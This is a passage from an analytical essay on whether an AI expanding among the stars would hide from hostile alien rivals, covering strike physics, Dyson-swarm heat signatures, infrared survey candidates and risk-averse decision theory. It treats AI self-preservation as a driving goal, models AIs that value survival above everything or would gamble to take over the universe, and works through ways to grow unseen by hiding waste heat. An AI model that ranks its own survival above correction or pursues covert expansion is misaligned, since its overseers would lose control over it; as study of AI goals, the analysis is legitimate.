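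Millidge's conclusion still holds with the corrected figures, but only for the case it describes. The critique calls the argument circular because it assumes equal sides, but it would be fairer to say that the argument doesn't cover unequal ones. A rival with a billion years' head start could have enough energy to waste a great deal of it on an attack. The economic reasoning also leaves out the attacker in the dark forest argument, who strikes to remove a danger, not to gain territory. If a civilization is nearly impossible to dislodge once it has filled a galaxy, a fearful rival has more reason to attack before then.

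### Between the stars of one galaxy

An AI that has just begun to spread would have to worry about rivals in its own galaxy, where distance protects it less. Suppose an attacker aims a laser at a habitat using light from the habitat, which changes its velocity by one metre per second just after that light leaves. If the attacker is 1,000 light-years away, the habitat can be up to 63 million kilometres from its expected position when the beam arrives. At 10 light-years, it can be at most 630,000 kilometres away from that position.

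The attacker could widen the beam to cover the whole area where the habitat might be. If the beam carried the full output of a Sun-like star from 10 light-years away, it would be about five times as intense as the light at the Sun's surface and would destroy the habitat. From 1,000 light-years away, it would be about 22 times as intense as sunlight at Earth, which a well-built machine might survive. To be as safe from an attacker 10 light-years away, the habitat would have to change its velocity by 100 metres per second, which is easy for a spacecraft but impossible for a planet.

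An attacker 10 light-years away would also need simpler equipment, since an array about 190 kilometres wide could focus on a spot 300 kilometres in radius. The light of a single star would take about a week to pull Earth apart, and would kill everything on the surface much sooner. An AI living in scattered, moving habitats might withstand a neighbour's lasers, but an AI built by humans would at first run on computers on Earth and could not survive such an attack while it still depended on them.

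Very fast craft would give a defender little warning. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (Reiss and Feng, 2025) considers civilizations that live aboard craft moving so close to light speed that 10,000 years outside pass as one year on board. Over a light-year of travel, such a craft falls only 0.15 seconds behind its own light, so a defender that first noticed it at that distance could do nothing.

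But the craft first has to reach that speed. Reiss and Feng calculate that this would take about 10,000 light-years at an acceleration equal to Earth's gravity, which is about what human passengers can tolerate. Light from the start of that run would reach the target almost a year before the craft did. A projectile without passengers could accelerate much harder. To reach the same speed over 10 light-years, it would have to sustain about a thousand times Earth's gravity. The light of its launch would still arrive eight or nine hours ahead, which would give a brief warning to a defender watching the right star.

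Speed also makes the craft that Reiss and Feng describe fragile. In a year, as measured from outside, it can shift sideways by less than 50,000 kilometres. Hitting a 100-kilogram object would release about as much energy as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs. A defender who knew the craft's path could destroy it by scattering debris there, although the craft could make this harder by varying its course. Reiss and Feng see this vulnerability as a strong motive for hiding. To those aboard, all of human history since hunter-gatherer times would appear to take about a year, so a dangerous rival could arise with almost no warning. An AI that spread at such speeds to outrun its rivals would face the same problems, although machines could turn more sharply than a craft full of people.

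Neither dispersal nor early warning would protect an AI from vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state that would spread at light speed and destroy everything it reached. Physicists do not know whether such a collapse is possible or whether anyone could trigger it. It would also kill the attacker. An attacker willing to die would not need to find a target first, so hiding or staying home would give an AI little protection.

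### Hunters that copy themselves

A rival might also send self-copying machines to track down the AI's outposts one by one. Most of the research on this concerns accidents where a copying error turns some of a civilization's self-copying probes into predators that consume the others. *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (Forgan, 2019) simulated 500 stars, each with its own populations of predators and prey, and let both spread to neighbouring stars.

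Forgan used the Lotka-Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to animals such as foxes and rabbits. In these equations, predators multiply in proportion to the prey they meet and otherwise die off at a steady rate. Their numbers stop changing when births equal deaths, which happens when

number of prey = predator death rate / predator birth rate per prey.

The predators therefore hold the prey down to this number but don't eliminate them, because with fewer prey the predators would decline too. Forgan found many stable outcomes with large numbers of prey. *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes* (2022) corrects some of Forgan's assumptions but still finds that predators cannot explain the silent sky. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) also predicts that the two populations will rise and fall in cycles rather than die out.

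These results should give an AI only limited reassurance. With the values in Forgan's basic run, each star could support 20,000 prey probes, but the formula gives an equilibrium of 1,000. The AI would survive but lose 95 percent of its machines, which might well count as most of what it values. The equations also rule out extinction by assumption, because they let a population become arbitrarily small but never reach zero. Forgan's predators starve when prey is scarce, whereas hunters that a rival had designed to destroy the AI could build copies of themselves from asteroids and keep searching.

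*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) gives a geometrical reason why predators, mutant probes that prey on the originals, would fail. It models the original probes as a growing disc. Predators appear later, somewhere inside that disc, and form their own. If both kinds of probe travel at the same speed and stop equally long to make copies, the predators' disc is always smaller, and in unlimited space they never catch all their prey. Predators that made fewer stops could overtake the prey in one direction, but not in every direction at once. A hostile rival's hunters, however, would come from outside and might be much faster than the AI's own probes, so they could get ahead of the AI and wait for it. The argument therefore applies better to an AI's own mutants than to its enemies.

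### How far the AI gets before the strike lands

Once an AI becomes visible, two boundaries move outward from its home. The light front encloses the region from which observers can already see its activity, and grows at light speed. The expansion front encloses the region that the AI itself has reached, and grows more slowly. A rival at distance *d* sees the AI when the light front arrives, after a time *d*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. If the rival immediately launches a projectile at speed *u*, the projectile lands at

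*d*/*c* + *d*/*u*.

If a rival is 1,000 light-years away and its projectile travels at 0.99 times light speed, the impact comes about 2,010 years after the expansion begins. By then, an expansion front moving at a tenth of light speed would have a radius of 201 light-years and enclose roughly 100,000 stars, assuming the density of stars near the Sun. The table gives the same calculation for nearer rivals, along with the longest warning the AI could have, which is the time between the arrival of light from the launch and the impact.

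| Distance of rival (light-years) | Years until impact | Longest warning | Radius of expansion front (light-years) | Other stars reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 37 days | 2 | none |
| 30 | 60 | 4 months | 6 | a few |
| 100 | 201 | 1 year | 20 | about 100 |
| 1,000 | 2,010 | 10 years | 201 | about 100,000 |

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light-years away, so only a rival within about 21 light-years could hit an AI that started on Earth before it reached another star. Of the at least a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, little more than a hundred are that close. If 10,000 rivals were spread evenly through the galaxy, the chance of having one within 21 light-years would be about one in 100,000. The nearest rival would typically be about 500 light-years away, and the AI would have reached more than 10,000 stars before that rival's projectile could arrive.

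A distant rival that fired only at activity it had seen would also never catch up with the AI's expansion. By the time it had noticed and hit one outpost, the AI would have founded others farther out. If the rival were 1,000 light-years away, there would always be about 200 light-years of territory at the AI's outer edge that it had not yet seen. To do better, the rival would have to fire at stars where it had seen nothing yet, timing each shot to arrive when it expected the AI to be there.

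A powerful rival could have enough energy to strike many stars. Launching 100,000 projectiles of a million tonnes each at 0.99 times light speed would take less than two days' output from a Sun-like star, if the launchers wasted no energy. But one projectile can destroy only a planet or a habitat, not everything orbiting a star. Building many separate, moving targets around each star would therefore protect the AI more than spreading to more stars. New outposts would have few such targets, so the edge of the AI's territory would be easier to destroy than its older systems.

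These figures rest on some assumptions that favour the AI, including that the front starts moving as soon as the AI becomes visible and never pauses to build new probes. The number of stars reached is proportional to the cube of the front's speed, so halving the speed cuts the number to an eighth. Eric Jones's estimate of sixty million years to fill the galaxy implies an average of about a six-hundredth of light speed. At that pace, the AI would not have reached another star by the time the projectile arrived from 1,000 light-years away. Jones was considering settlers, though, and machines that copy themselves would have less reason to stay long at each star.

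The example also assumes that the rival has no forces nearby. Korhonen suggests that an ancient and hostile civilization would have posted an armed sentinel at the next star. If the rival had done so, the relevant distance would be about four light-years, however far away the rival itself lived. The rival could also have begun to respond before the AI existed, because it might first notice human broadcasts. A rival within about 40 light-years that had reacted at once to the television signals of the 1940s could already have hit Earth.

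Other assumptions favour the rival, namely that it recognises the AI as soon as the AI's light arrives, fires at once and hits its target. In practice the rival would have to detect heat or other signs of a young AI's activity and work out what they meant, and each year this took would give the AI another year to expand.

A strike is therefore most likely to destroy an AI when the rival is close and the AI is young. One successful attack on its home system is enough to destroy an AI that never leaves. An AI that expands at a tenth of light speed could have outposts at dozens of stars within two centuries, and might then survive the loss of its home. But if it expands openly, its first launches could alert a nearby rival while it still has everything in one place. The danger of a strike gives an AI reason to leave home soon, but also to keep quiet at first, even if it plans to stop hiding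 once it is strong.

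## What would give an expanding AI away

The argument's fourth premise is that a rival is more likely to find an AI that expands than one that stays home. *D* is the difference between those two probabilities. It is small if expansion is hard to see, and also if the home system is easy to see, because a rival could then find the AI even if it stayed home.

### Radio, air and launches

Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025), in *Earth Detecting Earth*, calculated how far away humans could detect a copy of present-day Earth, using telescopes that exist or that astronomers are planning. Some of their results are:

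| Sign | Greatest distance (light-years) |
|---|---|
| Radar beams for studying planets and asteroids | 12,000 |
| Radio signals to distant spacecraft | 65 |
| Laser signals to distant spacecraft | 5.9 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in the air, largely from burning fuel | 5.7 |
| Mobile phone networks | 4.0 |
| City lights | 0.036 |

An observer at the nearest star with such equipment could not quite detect mobile networks, and city lights would be even harder to detect. Radar carries much farther because a large dish concentrates it into a narrow beam, but only an observer in the beam would receive it. The figure for nitrogen dioxide assumes 300 hours of observation with a space telescope about six metres wide, and the pollution levels of 1980, which were two to three times higher than today's.

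A rival might have better equipment than the array Sheikh and colleagues assumed, which had about 33,000 square metres of dishes. Detection range grows with the square root of the receiver's collecting area, so with 100 times that area, a little over three square kilometres, a rival could detect mobile networks from 40 light-years away. But an AI could fairly easily stop leaking radio waves by using cables and narrow laser beams.

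Launching probes doesn't have to be conspicuous either. Suppose the AI pushes its probes with a 100-gigawatt near-infrared laser, from an array one kilometre wide. To anyone inside the beam, the laser would look about 700 times as bright as the Sun from the same distance. But at ten light-years, the beam would be only about 230,000 kilometres across, less than the distance from Earth to the Moon.

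The beam would probably miss even a rival living at the probe's destination. A probe moving at a tenth of light speed takes a century to travel ten light-years, so the AI has to aim at the place where the star will be in a hundred years. The laser light gets there in ten years, 90 years before the star does. If the star drifts sideways at 20 kilometres per second, the beam misses it by about 380 times the distance between Earth and the Sun.

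Braking is riskier because it happens near anyone living at the destination. A one-tonne probe that slows from a tenth of light speed over ten years loses kinetic energy at an average rate of about 1.4 gigawatts, whether it fires an engine or uses a magnetic sail. That is far too little for telescopes like ours to detect from another star, but a rival with instruments in the destination system might detect it. The braking fleets in the war between galaxies had the same problem on a much larger scale.

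### Why captured starlight has to leave as heat

An AI that expands to gather resources will need power, and most of the power available at a star is its light. A Dyson swarm that absorbs this light must store the energy, send it away in another form, or radiate it as heat.

Storage soon fails. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, and a swarm with the mass of Earth that kept all of it would warm by more than 200 degrees an hour. Using the energy doesn't get rid of it either, since a computer turns all the electricity it draws into heat. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, therefore treats a long-lived swarm as a system in balance, which radiates energy as fast as it collects it. If the swarm surrounds the star at a distance *R* and radiates from its outer side, then

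*L* = 4π*R*<sup>2</sup>*σT*<sup>4</sup>,

where *L* is the power of the star, *T* the temperature of the swarm in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero) and *σ* a constant of nature, 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup> watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power.

At Earth's distance from the Sun, each square metre of the swarm has to radiate about 1,360 watts. Dividing by *σ* and taking the fourth root gives a temperature of 394 K, or 121 °C. A swarm that hot radiates most strongly in the infrared, at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. A complete swarm would block the star's visible light but radiate as much power as the star does.

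The AI could make the swarm colder by making it bigger. The heat radiated by each square metre is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature, so cooling the swarm to 50 K requires (394/50)<sup>4</sup>, or about 3,800, times the radiating area. The swarm would then sit 62 times as far from the Sun as Earth does, about twice as far out as Neptune. Wright estimates that a shell one centimetre thick at Earth's distance would need roughly the mass of Earth. A shell of the same thickness at the larger distance would need more than eight times the mass of all the Sun's planets combined. One Earth mass would be enough if the AI spread it into a film 2.6 micrometres thick.

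All this would leave the amount of heat unchanged but move the peak of the radiation to about 58 micrometres, where a rival would need a different telescope to see it. A colder swarm could also compute more, because the least energy a computer needs to erase one bit of information is proportional to its temperature. By Wright's formula, the swarm at 50 K could do about eight times as many calculations as the one at 394 K. But it would need 3,800 times the area to do so, and Wright expects builders who care about efficiency to prefer small, warm swarms. An AI with no fear of rivals would therefore probably build a small, warm swarm, which is the easiest kind to find.

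### What it costs to hide the heat

The surest way to give off less heat is to use less power. GJ 581, a small star 20 light-years away, has a natural disc of debris that absorbs about a ten-thousandth of its light and re-emits it at 30 to 50 K. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026) point out in the third *Project Hephaistos* paper that the main infrared survey of the sky cannot detect such a disc, although the Herschel space telescope has photographed this one at longer wavelengths.

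An AI that took the same 0.01 percent of the Sun's light would still have about two billion times as much power as humanity uses today. To radiate that power as heat at 50 K, it would need about two-fifths of the area of a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun. A rival that noticed the heat might well mistake it for dust. Giving up the rest of the light would be a major loss for an AI that wants as much energy as possible, but would hardly matter if its goals are modest.

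The AI could use more energy if it sent its waste heat only in chosen directions. Mirrors can confine the radiation to a cone, but if the temperature stays the same, the emitting surface must grow by a factor of 1/sin<sup>2</sup>*θ*, where *θ* is the angle between the middle of the cone and its edge. An angle of 10 degrees would require 33 times the area. The cone would cover less than one percent of the sky, but anyone inside it would see the source about 130 times brighter than if the heat went out evenly. The AI could point the cone out of the galaxy's disc, where there are fewer stars, but it could not be sure that no observers were inside it. Observers elsewhere might also notice that a star had gone dark.

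Wright also considers sending the energy out as a radio or laser beam. Some heat still has to leave, because starlight carries entropy, a measure of disorder, which no machine can destroy. With ideal equipment at Earth's distance from the Sun, about 97 percent of the power could leave in the beam and 3 percent as heat at 161 K. But the AI can't compute with the energy it beams away, because any energy it uses for computing turns into heat on the spot. It could use the beam to push probes or to power a distant site, which would then have to radiate the heat itself.

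An AI could also work far from any star, where astronomers surveying stars would not look. Sunlight is too weak to be of much use there. At 10,000 times Earth's distance from the Sun, among the outer comets, a collector would have to cover about half as much area as all of Earth's land to gather one gigawatt, the output of a large power station. Nuclear fusion would be more practical. If the AI could fuse ordinary hydrogen as the Sun does, a gigawatt would take about 50 kilograms a year, so comets could fuel small outposts for a very long time. But a site gives off as much heat as the power it uses, so an AI that used as much power as a star produces would also radiate that much energy, even in empty space.

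### What present telescopes have found

Astronomers have searched for the heat of Dyson swarms mostly with data from WISE, a space telescope that mapped the whole sky at infrared wavelengths of up to 22 micrometres. Griffith (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, used these data to examine about 100,000 galaxies. None had a civilization turning more than 85 percent of the starlight into heat at these wavelengths, and only 50 gave off enough infrared light for the share to be above half. Dust warmed by new stars can produce the same glow, so these 50, which include the merging galaxies of Arp 220, may have no such civilization. An AI that enclosed nearly every star in its galaxy would therefore be visible from other galaxies, even with our telescopes. The search would have missed an AI that enclosed a tenth of the stars, or one that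 kept its swarms very cold.

In the second *Project Hephaistos* paper, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years of Earth and reported seven candidates, all of them red dwarfs, which are small, faint stars. If the extra infrared light came from swarms, the swarms would be capturing 7 to 17 percent of the starlight and would have temperatures of about 100 to 275 K. Korn and colleagues added three more stars with weaker infrared signals and found that all ten otherwise look like ordinary red dwarfs.

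Most of the candidates now look like mistakes caused by blurred images. WISE cannot separate objects less than about 6 arcseconds apart at 12 micrometres, or 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometres (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). A dusty galaxy far behind a star can therefore make the star seem to glow. Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in the fourth *Project Hephaistos* paper, observed two candidates with the much sharper James Webb Space Telescope and found a galaxy about one arcsecond from each. *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G* (2025) traced the radio waves near a third to a distant galaxy with an active black hole. Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the rest against older images. The ten candidates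 now stand as follows:

| Candidate | Status |
|---|---|
| D, E, G | Background galaxy found |
| B, C | Strong evidence of a background galaxy |
| A | Suggestive evidence of one |
| H, J | Possible background sources nearby, but not in quite the right place |
| F, I | No other source found so far |

Suazo and colleagues had expected few such coincidences. They put the chance of a suitable galaxy lying close behind any one star at about 1 in 80,000, and applied it only to the 200,000 stars that WISE had detected at its longer wavelengths. Zackrisson and colleagues point out that WISE may have detected some of those stars at these wavelengths only because a galaxy was behind them. The same odds would give about 60 coincidences among all five million stars, although other checks would have removed many of them. Candidates F and I may well turn out to be galaxies too. *A Less Terrifying Universe?*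 (2025) describes a separate search by Contardo and Hogg that reported 54 more candidates, but unusual infrared light alone does not establish that a star has a swarm.

A rival with no better technology than ours could therefore notice, from hundreds of light-years away, a warm swarm that captured a tenth of a star's light. Without a sharper telescope, it would have trouble telling the swarm from dust or a background galaxy, and it might hesitate to attack because striking at a false alarm could expose it for no gain. A more advanced rival would presumably have such telescopes already. Open expansion with large swarms makes *D* large for rivals that know nothing about the AI's home.

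### A forest that is not dark

Hidden rivals may not exist. Smith (2024), in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, objects that the forest "isn't actually very dark." Liu's story requires that a quiet civilization will probably go unnoticed. But space is mostly transparent, and an advanced civilization could build huge telescopes or send probes to inspect one star after another without waiting for a broadcast.

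Smith adds that if every civilization avoids building anything visible, it is unclear who would do the killing. This part of the objection is weaker, because killing takes little power compared with a star's output. With perfectly efficient equipment, a hidden rival using only a ten-thousandth of the output of a Sun-like star could launch a million-tonne projectile at 0.99 times light speed about every four hours. The launches might reveal the rival, but it would not need a conspicuous Dyson swarm to power them.

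Keeping quiet may achieve little, as Earth shows. Its air has contained oxygen from photosynthesis for more than two billion years. Without living things to replace it, the oxygen would gradually disappear as it reacted with rocks and volcanic gases, so an observer who found it in the planet's spectrum would have good reason to suspect life. The light carrying this evidence crossed the galaxy long ago, so a rival anywhere in the Milky Way with good enough telescopes could have listed Earth as a living planet before it had any animals. Light from an AI that began expanding a century ago would have travelled only 100 light-years.

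This changes the value of *D*. Let *b* be the chance that a rival already has the AI's home on its list of targets, and *e* the chance that open expansion would reveal the AI to a rival that does not. The chance that the rival finds it is *b* if the AI stays home and *b* + (1 − *b*)*e* if it expands, so

*D* = (1 − *b*)*e*.

If *e* is 0.5, *D* is 0.5 when nobody knows about the home system but only 0.1 when *b* is 0.8, because expanding adds little to a danger that already exists.

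Leaving can even make the AI safer. A strike on a listed planet might miss outposts near stars that never had a living planet. Suppose that leaving makes a strike *k* times as likely, and that if one comes, at least one outpost survives with probability *s*. If a strike always destroys whatever is at home, leaving is safer as long as

*k* < 1/(1 − *s*).

If an outpost has a 90 percent chance of surviving a strike, leaving could make a strike almost ten times as likely and still improve the AI's chances of survival.

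This assumes that rivals attack planets just for having life. They may instead attack only when they see technology, or only when they see growth. Living planets could be common and nearly all harmless, and destroying every one would then be a lot of work for little added safety. Earth's long survival is also evidence about how many rivals attack living planets. If rivals wait for something more threatening than oxygen, being on a list of living planets does not make Earth a target, and *b* may be close to zero.

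A rival could still use the list to decide where to look. If the rival attacks wherever it finds technology, an AI on Earth is in danger even if it never launches a probe, because human industry is already changing the air. Sheikh and colleagues note that humans release carbon dioxide about ten times as fast as one of the most rapid natural releases in Earth's recent geological history. A rival that had measured the planet's air for long enough could recognise the change as industrial by its speed. Staying home would protect the AI only if it also stopped the pollution, and even then, light carrying signs of past pollution would keep travelling outward.

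An AI has the best reason to stay where it is if its rival attacks only AIs that expand. Such a rival would ignore an AI that kept to one system and used little power, so the AI would not need outposts for protection, and founding them might provoke an attack. An AI that still wanted to spread would have to keep its growth too faint for the rival to notice. A rival that had been watching Earth since before humans existed might notice quite small changes.

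## What a risk-averse AI would choose

Two AIs could agree on all the facts about hidden rivals and still make opposite choices if only one of them would risk its existence to win a galaxy. The fifth premise is that the AI gives the danger more weight than the gains from expanding. Whether it does depends on how much it values more resources once it has a few, and on how bad it considers its own destruction.

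### Kinds of risk attitude

Risk aversion means preferring a safer prospect to a riskier one with an equal or higher average payoff. Economists measure it by the certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent considers as good as a given gamble. A coin toss between $100 and nothing pays $50 on average. An agent that considers the toss as good as a sure $50 is risk-neutral, and one that would accept a smaller sure amount instead is risk-averse.

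The philosophers Thornley and MacAskill (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, recommend training AIs to be risk-averse about resources. In their main example, an AI values a sum of *x* dollars at

1 − *e*<sup>−0.01*x*</sup>,

which rises quickly at first and then flattens out just below 1. Having $100 is worth 0.632 to this AI, so an even chance of $100 is worth 0.316. A sure $38 is worth the same, as Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, also calculate. The AI would give up $12 of average payoff for certainty because its first $50 is worth 0.393 and its second $50 only 0.239.

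An agent might take the sure thing because it dislikes risk itself, or because it has little use for a large amount. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* that economic models often combine these two reasons, although they are distinct. Either could keep an AI from gambling on a galaxy, but the second is easier to predict because it follows from the AI's goals.

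Three kinds of agent cover most of the possibilities. One is a proportional agent, which values resources in proportion to their amount, so it values two star systems twice as much as one. Thornley and MacAskill describe an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible on average and can turn each extra unit of resources into one more paperclip. If this AI thought it had an even chance of taking over the universe, people would have to offer it more than half the universe to keep it from trying.

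A satiable agent's value levels off as its resources grow. Under the formula above, an AI with $1,000 would already have 99.995 percent of the value it could ever get. It would prefer a 51 percent chance of $394 to a 50 percent chance of the whole universe.

Value can level off much later. If the number in the formula is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI is almost risk-neutral about ordinary sums and values a sure $1,000 about as much as a 50 percent chance of $2,001. Yet it would still prefer a 51 percent chance of $3.94 million to a 50 percent chance of the universe. Nobody could tell from its choices about small sums that it values a galaxy barely more than a few million dollars.

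A survival-first agent ranks any gain in its chance of survival above every other gain. It cares about resources only when two options are equally safe, or when the resources would help it survive.

### Ou's rule for hiding

*Dark Forest Theory* contains a rule that makes the fifth premise exact. Let *d* be the amount by which openness raises the chance that someone finds a civilization, and *h* the amount by which discovery raises its chance of death. As before, *M* is the loss from death. Openness then costs the civilization *dhM* on average. If it hides, it gives up the benefits of openness, *B*, and pays whatever hiding costs, *C*. Hiding is therefore better when

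*d* × *h* × *M* > *B* + *C*.

In the product *R* × *D* × *S* × *K* from the original argument, *R* × *D* corresponds to *d* and *S* × *K* to *h*. The product was 1 in 400 in that argument's example, so in that case an AI should hide if death would be more than 400 times as bad as losing what it gives up by hiding.

The rule needs weaker assumptions than the case for striking first. Suppose that one civilization in ten is hostile and that strikes work only 30 percent of the time. Even if peaceful civilizations never strike, being discovered by a rival of unknown character carries a 3 percent risk of death. With the same weapons, a first strike would make sense only if a civilization thought its rival was more than 70 percent likely to attack, no matter how much it feared death, because a failed strike can be fatal too.

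Hiding carries no such risk in Ou's model. The loss from hiding is fixed, so a large enough loss from death always outweighs it. A civilization deciding whether to hide also doesn't have to guess what its peaceful rivals will do, as long as some rivals are hostile and openness makes discovery more likely.

If *M* has no limit, any risk of a fatal strike is enough to justify hiding, however small *d* and *h* are. A survival-first agent would reason this way. If hiding were safer, it would cancel a project worth ten billion star systems, whether the chance that a fatal strike would follow was one in ten or one in a trillion.

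Liu's first axiom does not quite imply such extreme caution. Ou reads it as saying that a civilization prefers any outcome in which it survives to any outcome in which it does not. Suppose that survival is worth between 0 and 1, depending on how good the life is, and that death is worth -3. The civilization then satisfies the axiom, because even the worst life is better than death. But it would still accept a 10 percent risk of death to move from a life worth 0 to one worth 1, since the average gain is 0.9 and the average loss is only 0.3. Similarly, people who prefer any life to death still accept the small risk of crossing a road. A survival-first agent requires the stronger assumption that the civilization will accept no extra risk of death for any reward, and the novel never argues for that.

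Ou designed the rule for broadcasting, which leaves the sender as easy to kill as before. Expansion is different because outposts at many stars can make an AI safer, even if they also make it much more likely to be discovered. In that case, even an AI with an unlimited fear of death should expand.

### One choice, four sets of values

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI has a 95 percent chance of surviving if it stays home with one star system. Quiet expansion raises that chance to 97 percent, because the AI's outposts protect it and few rivals notice them, and leaves it with a million systems if it survives. Open expansion lowers the chance to 90 percent but leaves a surviving AI with ten billion systems. The AI values death at zero. Each entry in the middle three columns is the chance of survival multiplied by what the AI's holdings are worth to it, except in the last row, where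 the AI cares only about survival.

| What the AI values | Staying home | Quiet expansion | Open expansion | Choice | Survival rate at which open expansion stops being best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | 0.95 | 970,000 | 9 billion | Open expansion | 0.01% |
| Logarithm of the number of systems (base 10) | 0 | 5.82 | 9.00 | Open expansion | 58% |
| *x*/(*x* + 1000), where *x* is the number of systems | 0.00095 | 0.969 | 0.900 | Quiet expansion | 96.9% |
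| Survival alone | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.90 | Quiet expansion | 97% |

Fear of rivals barely affects the proportional agent. It would expand openly even with a 99.9 percent chance of being killed, because the 0.1 percent chance of survival would still give it an expected ten million systems, ten times as many as quiet expansion could.

The AI in the second row is risk-averse. It would accept a sure ten systems in place of an even chance of one or a hundred, although the gamble averages 50.5. Yet it too expands openly, so risk aversion alone does not make an AI hide. Its utility is the logarithm of the number of systems, which grows slowly but without limit, and going from a million systems to ten billion adds as much utility as going from one to ten thousand.

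The result for the logarithm also depends on the value assigned to death. A value of zero makes death no worse than holding one system, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If the value were −46, quiet expansion would score slightly higher, at 4.44 against 4.40. If death were counted as holding zero systems, its value would be minus infinity. Every course carries some risk of death, so all three would then average minus infinity, and the AI could not use averages to choose between them.

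For the satiable agent in the third row, a thousand systems provide half of all possible value and a million provide 99.9 percent. The extra systems from open expansion are worth almost nothing to it, so it chooses the safer kind of expansion. It does not stay home, because a single system would provide only a thousandth of the possible value.

The AI does not stay home in any of these cases. Now suppose that quiet expansion is riskier than it seemed, perhaps because a rival might notice the probes arriving, and that the AI has a 94 percent chance of surviving it. The survival-first agent now stays home, because doing so raises its chance of survival by one percentage point. The other three agents make the same choices as before. Quiet expansion is still worth 0.939 to the satiable agent, far more than staying home.

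A satiable agent would also stay home if one system more than satisfied it. If the 1000 in the third row is changed to 0.001, a thousandth of a system provides half of all possible value. With a 94 percent chance of surviving quiet expansion, staying home is then worth 0.949, quiet expansion 0.940 and open expansion 0.900. Thornley and MacAskill's AI, which is nearly satisfied with $1,000, would be an extreme case. Such an AI acts much like a survival-first agent, although it may not value survival for its own sake, because it has little left to gain but could lose what it has. But at the original 97 percent, it would expand quietly, since outposts would make it safer.

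The argument so far assumes that an AI loses everything when it is destroyed, which is false for some goals. If an AI wants to have made as many paperclips as possible, destroying it does not undo the paperclips it has already made. Thornley expects risk-averse AIs to have a strong incentive to "bank" gains in this way, and gives the example of an AI that launches paperclips into space because it wants them to exist in the year 3000. Paperclips drifting between the stars need no power and give off little heat, so a rival would have trouble finding them. An AI that has banked its gains has less to lose from a strike, which lowers *M* in Ou's rule and weakens its reason to hide. But an AI that wants to go on doing something, such as guarding a place or thinking, can't bank its gains so easily.

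The visibility objection would still apply to any proportional agent that got the chance to spread. Risk aversion could explain the silent sky only if almost every AI were satiable or survival-first, however different their makers.

### Expansion as self-defence

An AI that stays home leaves the surrounding stars for others to take. Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes’ rule, and existential risk management*, argue that staying home is dangerous even for a peaceful species with no wish to expand. In a passage that Naudé quotes, they reason that evolution could easily produce an imperialistic or murderous species on a distant planet. If that species took the nearby resources, it might eventually overpower a species that had stayed home. They conclude that settling one's neighbourhood "might be a prudent means of self-defense."

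The argument rests on fear rather than greed, so it also applies to an AI that puts survival first. A rival that settled the nearest stars could attack from much closer. The AI's own outposts would keep that rival farther away and give the AI somewhere to recover after an attack.

Fear can even lead a cautious AI to take large risks. Suppose war is certain, and an AI needs at least a thousand systems to survive it. An AI with only one system would die if it didn't expand, so any plan that might bring it a thousand systems would improve its chances, even one that was 90 percent likely to kill it. Once it had a thousand, it would stop taking risks.

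Satiable agents may also have reason to expand to pre-empt others, which researchers quoted by SciTechDaily call "perhaps the best reason for expansion." One of them, Anders Sandberg, gives the example of an alien species that wants to turn the universe into parking lots. Others might want to stop it even if they don't want to own the universe themselves. An AI that cared about what happens in distant systems could want to get there first for the same reason, even if it needed hardly any resources itself.

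But expansion also draws dangerous attention. Naudé cites a 2011 warning by Seth Baum and two colleagues that humanity should avoid looking like a rapidly expanding civilization, in case another civilization attacks before humanity can grow into a threat. A rival watching from many light-years away could not easily tell a defensive ring of outposts from the start of a conquest. If several civilizations settled their neighbourhoods only for protection, each would see the others spreading and have more reason for fear. The same chain of suspicion would arise, but over actions that really do make each side more dangerous.

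Naudé favours economic growth and faster AI development until humans can expand into the galaxy, but also suggests that humanity keep radio silence and avoid appearing expansive. Those aims conflict unless humans, or an AI, can expand without being noticed.

Which danger matters more depends on what rivals want. Hiding offers little protection against a rival that wants territory, because it would take the stars whether or not it had noticed anyone there. Against a rival that wants only to remove threats, building outposts to survive an attack may provoke one. Miller and Felton's argument is more convincing if territorial rivals are common, but they don't show that this is so. Their argument also supports open expansion over quiet expansion only where visible strength would deter a rival from moving in. The two dangers also arrive at different times, since a first launch may attract notice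 long before any settler reaches the neighbourhood.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

So far the AI has had definite probabilities to work with. A real AI would have very little evidence for any of them, and might decide to guard against the worst case instead. That might not lead it to hide, because staying home has a worst case too.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the AI might live in either of two galaxies. In one, hunters attack whatever expands, so the AI has a 99 percent chance of surviving if it stays home and a 50 percent chance if it expands. In the other, settlers or killer probes eventually reach every star, so its chance is 30 percent if it stays home and 80 percent if it expands. An AI that guards against the worst case would expand, because its lowest chance of survival is 50 percent if it expands and 30 percent if it stays home. If the hunters were deadlier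 and left an expanding AI only a 20 percent chance, it would stay home. With the original figures, an AI that assigned a probability to each galaxy and cared only about survival would stay home if it thought the hunters' galaxy at least 51 percent likely.

Naudé suggests that speeding up AI development may be a precaution, because without advanced AI humans could not detect alien machines or defend themselves. Many people who fear AI want to slow it down, also as a precaution. The two policies guard against different disasters, and calling either one a precaution doesn't show which disaster is more likely.

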